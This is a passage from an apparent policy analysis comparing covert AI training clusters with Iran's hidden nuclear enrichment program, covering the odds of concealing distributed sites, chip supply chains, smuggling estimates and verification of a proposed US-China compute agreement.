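Part of modern training also divides more easily than the runs in the table suggest. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training then favors the better ones. Separate sites can generate these attempts using slightly outdated copies of the model. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect did this with more than 800 machines for its INTELLECT-2 model, and that generating the attempts took four times as much computation as the training. A state might therefore keep one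 modest training site and generate the attempts, which take most of the computation, at many other sites.

### The odds of keeping every site secret

Dividing a cluster makes each site harder to find but increases the number of sites that must stay hidden. Suppose each of ten sites has an independent 10 percent chance of discovery. The chance that all ten stay secret is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The next table applies the same formula to 100,000 H100s. It also uses the cautious estimates of lost computation to show how long the divided chips would take to match a single-site training run of 10^27 operations.

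| | One site | Ten sites | A hundred sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per site | 130–150 MW | 13–15 MW | 1.3–1.5 MW |
| Time to match 10^27 operations | 9.5 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| Chance that all stay secret, at 10% risk each | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| Risk per site that gives an even chance of full secrecy | 50% | 6.7% | 0.7% |

A 150-megawatt site would be much easier to find than a 1.4-megawatt one, so the bottom row is the more useful comparison. If one large site has a 50 percent risk of being found, a hundred small sites are better for secrecy only if each has a risk below 0.7 percent. That is hard to achieve for a building that needs a thousand restricted chips and people to look after them. Ten sites could each carry a higher risk, but each would still use more than 10 megawatts, and satellites found every data center above that level in Clymer's test.

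Iran Watch assumes that every day of a secret project carries some chance of a leak or a mistake, so the risk grows with time. If each of ten sites had a 1 percent chance of discovery per month, the chance that all stayed secret for the 15-month run would be about 22 percent.

By this calculation, enrichment is much easier to keep secret, because one small plant can make a bomb's worth of uranium a year. A state might build two or three plants for safety, and if each had a 10 percent risk of discovery, the chance of all three staying secret would be 73 percent. A large training cluster would have to divide its work among many sites to bring the power used at each one down to a similar level.

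Full secrecy also matters less to some governments than to others. An inspector needs to find only one undeclared site to prove a violation, but an attacker who wants to stop the project has to find most of the sites. If each of ten sites has a 10 percent risk of being found, the chance that at least eight stay hidden is 93 percent. Training might well continue after the loss of one or two, since Google designed its method so that the remaining sites keep working when one fails. Each site also holds a full copy of the model, so the work would survive if an attacker missed even one. However, anyone who raided a single site could take the whole model.

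### Shared suppliers, staff and network links

The sites are unlikely to be discovered independently of one another. The opposition group that exposed Natanz in 2002 also exposed the Arak site, and a single Israeli raid on an archive yielded documents about many parts of Iran's weapons program. Iran Watch argues that the strikes of June 2025 proved how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated the nuclear program, which would make any new secret site risky.

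AI sites sharing a training run would probably have even more in common. They would need the same scarce chips, perhaps bought through the same middlemen, and some of the same specialists to set up and repair each site. They would also have to exchange data throughout the run, so their operator could not cut each one off from the outside world, as it could with a single cluster.

The effect on the 35 percent figure depends on how the sites are connected. The next table shows some possibilities for ten sites. The 5 and 20 percent chances of a shared leak are only illustrations.

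| Assumption | All ten stay secret | At least eight stay secret | All ten exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk each, independent | 35% | 93% | almost never |
| 10% risk each, including a 5% chance of a leak that exposes every site | 55% | 94% | 5% |
| 10% risk each, plus a separate 20% chance of such a leak | 28% | 74% | 20% |
| 10% risk each, but any discovery leads to all the others | 35% | 35% | 65% |

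If each site's total risk of discovery stays at 10 percent, shared risk raises the chance that no site is found, because discoveries tend to happen together. But common suppliers and network links would probably add to each site's risk, and investigators who found one site would look for its suppliers, staff and connections. The last two rows therefore seem more realistic. In the last row, dividing the cluster gives almost no protection against an attacker who can follow those connections before the operator moves the chips.

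### How fast the number of sites could shrink

Better algorithms and chips would reduce the number of sites needed to train a model of a given ability. At Scher and Thiergart's rates of improvement, threefold a year for algorithms and 1.6-fold for computing per watt, the power required falls nearly fivefold a year. The algorithm figure is an average, and individual advances vary. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that one group's new training recipe ran 3.6 times as fast as its earlier one in practice, compared with 6.7 times in theory.

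At those rates, work that takes a hundred 1.4-megawatt sites today would need 21 such sites after one year, five after two years and one after three. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all stayed secret would rise from 37 percent today to 81, 95 and 99 percent over those three years. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that low-communication training adds to the problem, because it lets a state use scattered hardware that was once of little use for a large training run.

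An agreement that kept new chips out of secret sites would slow this down. A state with only its existing chips would still benefit from better algorithms, which are much harder to control because they can spread as papers and code. If algorithms improved threefold each year and the state added no hardware, the number of sites needed would fall from a hundred to 34 after one year, 12 after two and four after three.

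## Where centrifuges and accelerators come from

Keeping new chips out of secret sites requires tracking them from the factory to the data center. Foreign governments had a similar chance to track Iran's centrifuges, because the first ones relied on foreign designs and parts. They lost much of that chance as Iran learned to make the machines itself.

### From Khan's network to Iranian workshops

Iran got its first centrifuge designs from A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who ran a smuggling network for nuclear technology. Khan worked in the 1970s for Urenco, a British-German-Dutch enrichment company, and stole its designs for Pakistan. Pakistan copied a Dutch model to make its P-1 centrifuge and a German model to make its P-2. According to Iran Watch, Khan supplied Iran with incomplete P-1 designs and some parts in the late 1980s, then fuller designs and parts for both machines in the mid-1990s.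 The IR-1, Iran's version of the P-1, became the country's most common centrifuge.

Building a centrifuge takes more than a blueprint, because a rotor that is slightly unbalanced or too weak breaks apart at full speed. Between 1985 and 2002, by the IAEA's count, Iran obtained about 2,000 components and some partly assembled units, from Khan's network and by buying directly. It reportedly also imported materials and machines to make more: high-strength aluminum for the rotors, an especially strong steel for the flexible joints between rotor sections, machines for forming metal into thin-walled tubes, and machines for balancing the tubes.

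Each of these purchases involved a foreign seller who might talk or a shipment that someone might notice, and such clues reportedly helped American analysts identify Natanz. Buying finished parts became harder after Khan's network was exposed, and international sanctions followed in 2006. Iran Watch thinks these pressures may have helped push Iran to make the parts at home.

In 2011 a United Nations panel listed items that Iran still could not make, and found that it was seeking them from high-quality suppliers in countries with strict export controls. Some buyers asked for goods just below the specifications that would have required a license. Iran said that year that it could make carbon fiber, which its better centrifuges use for rotors. But it kept looking for high-grade fiber and the machines to wind it until at least 2013. It also sought frequency converters, and pressure sensors for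 the vacuum system. A center at Fordow has reportedly made such sensors since 2019.

By 2021 Iran Watch judged that foreign purchases of these items were probably no longer a bottleneck, although Iran might still need to import some machine tools, magnets and special oils for newer models. Each part that Iran learned to make also meant fewer purchases that a foreign agency could notice.

### The centrifuges that nobody counted

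Inspectors can make up for missing purchase records by counting centrifuges where Iran makes them, but the IAEA lost access to the workshops in February 2021.

After the strikes of June 2025, Iran Watch estimated how many spare centrifuges Iran might have. In February 2021 Iran had installed, or was installing, about 1,300 centrifuges of its three main advanced models. By May 2025 it had about 14,600, so it must have made at least 13,300 in a little over four years, or roughly 260 a month. If it made 10 percent more than it installed, it had about 1,330 spares, equal to five months of production.

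The 10 percent is an assumption, and nobody has shown that the spare machines exist. If they do, they could perform about 6,100 SWU a year, based on Iran Watch's figures for each model. That is enough to produce material for about three bombs every two years from natural uranium, or for five bombs in about five weeks from Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. It would take some 7,600 of the old IR-1s to do as much work, so a small error in the count has become more serious as the machines have improved.

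Nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges were installed but not running in late May 2025, and some may be salvageable after the bombing. Israel destroyed the centrifuge factory at Karaj, which makes it harder for Iran to build more but doesn't affect any machines it may already have stored elsewhere.

### The narrow points in making an accelerator

Accelerators come from a much narrower supply chain. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers using machines that project it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. TSMC then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies and packages them with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly.

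Koopmanschap and Barten list SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors, and no other company can match the scale and quality of its packaging. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore see nearly every leading accelerator before it reached a customer.

One proposal is to record each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging until workers install it in a monitored data center. Governments would normally refuse transfers outside this system and would halt production at any factory they could not track. If this worked, new chips could not reach a secret site, so inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

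Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could not build a secret chip factory, at least not for leading AI chips in the next few years, because the factory would be too large and complex. Centrifuge work is easier to hide. Many companies make metal tubes and frequency converters, which have many ordinary uses, and Iran did its early centrifuge testing in a workshop in Tehran.

Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal assumes, however, that governments enforce the rules on their own territory. It leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This gap is serious for a country with its own chip plants, though it matters little for one that imports all its chips.

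### Tracing the chips that already exist

An agreement would also have to deal with the millions of chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten used public data to match 78 percent of leading AI chips to an owner, and they expect further work to leave only about 5 percent unknown.

Knowing who owns AI chips is not enough to locate them, because a cloud company may spread its chips over dozens of buildings. Epoch AI's public list of sites probably covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

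Governments should be able to do better, because they can demand private sales records. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most detailed public estimate of how much better. In its recommended path, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and move nearly all their chips to data centers that each side can audit.

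In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two countries would find the chips. Most are in data centers that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much power. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

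That is much higher than 78 percent. It seems plausible for chips that Nvidia sold to the largest cloud companies, which have little reason to lie about them. It is harder to believe for chips that passed through several resellers, since a sales record identifies only the first buyer.

### How much China could hide before a deal

The AI Futures Project also estimated how much of the world's AI computing power China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumed that China would competently divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States would carry out its side of the plan competently too. The project's 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent, though American officials might still have strong suspicions.

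The analysis starts with the number of chips China could divert. It then covers the chance that someone discovers the secret project, and how quickly the project could improve its AI with so little computing power and whatever it learned from outside research.

Even a small percentage of the world's stock can be a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the scenario, the total is about 200 million at the start of 2029. The table applies the project's range to both totals, with a middle row for the 500,000 H100-equivalents that a secret Chinese project has in the scenario. The power figures assume chips as efficient as those Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028.

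| Share of world stock | At the end of 2025 | At the start of 2029 | Power needed in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 22,000 | 200,000 | about 90 MW |
| 0.25 percent | 55,000 | 500,000 | about 220 MW |
| 1.4 percent | 310,000 | 2.8 million | about 1.2 GW |

At the top of the range, China would have hidden about 15 percent of the computing power it owned at the end of 2025. By 2029, even the lowest share would need far more than about 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites start to find ordinary data centers reliably. The project's scenario therefore puts the secret site under a hydroelectric dam, which could supply plenty of cold water, as well as electricity that doesn't pass through the public grid.

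The project does not expect such a site to change the outcome very often. In a reply to critics posted with *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders said that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The defender estimated about a 10 percent chance that a secret project would develop AI better than top human experts by 2040 without anyone noticing, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal itself would collapse or become much weaker by then.

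#### Objections to the estimate

One objection is that Plan A makes AI research public, so people working on the secret project could read it. Some readers wondered why a project that began about a year away from superintelligence would still need more than a decade. The reply is that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the secret site would have perhaps 1/400 of the world's total. Regulators would also steer the legal companies toward improving their models with more chips rather than better algorithms, and a secret site could not copy that approach.

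This is a good answer as long as the relation between computing power and progress holds. A critic in *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* asked what would happen if the secret project found a radically more efficient, brain-like design. The reply was that people have long thought about such designs without success, so a sudden breakthrough on a small amount of hardware seems unlikely. That is reasonable evidence, but the project's 10 percent depends on it, and there is no good way to check the odds of a discovery nobody has made.

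In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that the system would work without trust. He argues that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its computing power, as well as the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the rules for judging evidence. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

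I think the point about the initial declaration is the most serious, because inspectors cannot tell that 1.4 percent is missing unless they know the total. The United States can get Nvidia's sales records whether or not China cooperates, but for chips that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made, the best records are in China.

### How Nvidia's chips reached China anyway

Export controls have already tested how well governments can track chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

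Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, with more weight on the first. The first starts from public allegations that chips went missing or reached the wrong buyer, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and adds an estimate of unreported cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each sells and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a middleman, which gives about 700,000.

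The weakest number is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The agreement between the two estimates offers some reassurance. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers some too, since it also concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine American controls significantly. But Epoch AI borrowed part of its gray-market method from CNAS, so the two studies are not fully independent.

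| Alleged case | H100-equivalents | Source of the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | about 141,000 | American indictment |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | about 111,000 | Bloomberg reporting |
| Sales in China, April–July 2025 | about 44,000 | Financial Times reporting |
| Hao Global, a Texas shell company | 1,776 | plea deal |

The sales the Financial Times found may include some of the Supermicro servers, so adding the rows together could count those servers twice. Courts have not yet tested many of these allegations.

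The Megaspeed case arose from a gap between two chip counts. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's check of its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. IAEA inspectors similarly compare the uranium that entered a plant with what they can find. The difference of about 50,000 does not show where those chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in early December that the company had broken no trade laws.

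Sales records can mislead an investigator, as they could have in the case of Hao Global, a Houston company. The Wire China reports that the company's owner, a Texas businessman, used it to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo. Lenovo said the deal had looked like a standard sale within the United States, and that the customer had falsified its identity and paperwork. An investigator who relied on Lenovo's records would have looked for the chips in Texas. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

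Inspections can also mislead. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to visit and check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Customs data seems to reveal smaller deals. C4ADS identified 50 shipments sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment.

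The smugglers may also have had official help. Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, relays a report that China's spy agency has run a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips.

Subtracting every chip in a public case from Epoch AI's middle estimate leaves about 380,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.7 percent of the world's stock. That is slightly more than the top of the AI Futures Project's range for what China could divert without unambiguous evidence. The comparison is rough, because the smuggling took at least two years and American intelligence may know of cases that the public doesn't. But it suggests that the project's upper figure is too low unless enforcement becomes much better than it was in 2024 and 2025, as the project assumes it will.

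Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from everyone, though. Selling them is legal in China, where some vendors sold a few dozen a month, and companies could use them in ordinary data centers. A government assembling a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 15 percent of the estimated total, and buying that many might attract attention.

### What Huawei can make

A state that makes its own AI chips doesn't need to smuggle them in. China's main domestic suppliers are Huawei and SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argued that American controls could succeed only if they both stopped large-scale smuggling and kept these two companies from becoming a viable source of AI chips.

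American and allied controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. But the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes a gap in the 2022 controls that still lets Chinese manufacturers acquire older deep ultraviolet machines, which they have adapted to make more advanced chips. Making these chips with the older machines requires exposing some layers several times, which is slower and makes errors more likely.

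Huawei's output remains a fraction of what Nvidia and its suppliers produce. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, June 2026) reported that China wanted domestic chips to make up 80 percent of a national network of AI data centers by 2028. James warned that limited chip production could get in the way. Memory is another constraint, since none of the three memory companies that Koopmanschap and Barten list is Chinese.

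Huawei has also used foreign parts, much as Iran's early program did. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, reports that Huawei bought more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of American controls. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two dies, so this was enough for up to a million chips before any losses in packaging. A million chips with the average performance of those in Huawei's Horinger data center would equal about 700,000 H100s. This scheme may therefore have given China about as much computing power as all the smuggling of finished chips.

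TSMC was supposed to be the easiest place in the supply chain to monitor, but it did not stop those orders in time. The American government has since required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. An arms control inspector at the factory might have noticed the problem sooner, but would also have had to find out who was behind the shell companies.

### Whether a chipmaking state resembles Iran

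China's accelerators would be harder for an inspector to count than Iran's centrifuges in one respect. The IAEA has a starting figure for Iran because it monitored centrifuge production there for some years before losing access. No outside body has ever counted Huawei's chips, which is one reason Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger was so uncertain.

Under an agreement, China would have to declare its past production. Inspectors could compare the declaration with factory records and with what SMIC's machines could have made. They could also check it separately against foreign memory makers' sales records, because accelerators need high-bandwidth memory and those records are kept outside China. This check would be weaker if China had stockpiled memory or learned to make enough of its own.

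Suppose, as an illustration, that Huawei had made a million chips and China declared 900,000. The next table compares this 10 percent error with the same error in the count of Iran's advanced centrifuges. It uses the power per chip at Horinger and the 100 to 300 watts per centrifuge assumed for Natanz.

| | Iran's centrifuges | Huawei's accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Machines missing from the count | about 1,330 | 100,000 |
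| What they could do | uranium for about three bombs every two years | as much computing as about 72,000 H100s |
| Power | 0.13–0.4 MW | about 150 MW |

The missing centrifuges would fit in a workshop, while running the missing accelerators would take almost as much power as Huawei's flagship site uses. China could quite easily hide the chips in a warehouse, but could not use them there without that much power.

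Iran could also hide a new centrifuge workshop more easily than SMIC could hide a new chip plant, since the workshop's machine tools and materials are hard to distinguish from those of ordinary industry. Once inspectors were watching SMIC's known factories, a secret cluster would be limited to chips that China had set aside earlier or could smuggle out.

The months before an agreement are especially important because a government that expected an inventory would have good reason to move chips off its books first, as the AI Futures Project assumes China would. Starting the count before negotiations finished would leave less time for this, but either side might refuse to open its records before it knew what it would get in return.

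Few governments have this option, because few have factories that can make AI chips. The others are closer to Iran in the 1990s, when it still depended on foreign suppliers, and they have no obvious way to replace their own suppliers with domestic workshops. A Gulf state that wanted a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would have to buy the chips either from a seller that might report the order or through middlemen like those in the American indictments.
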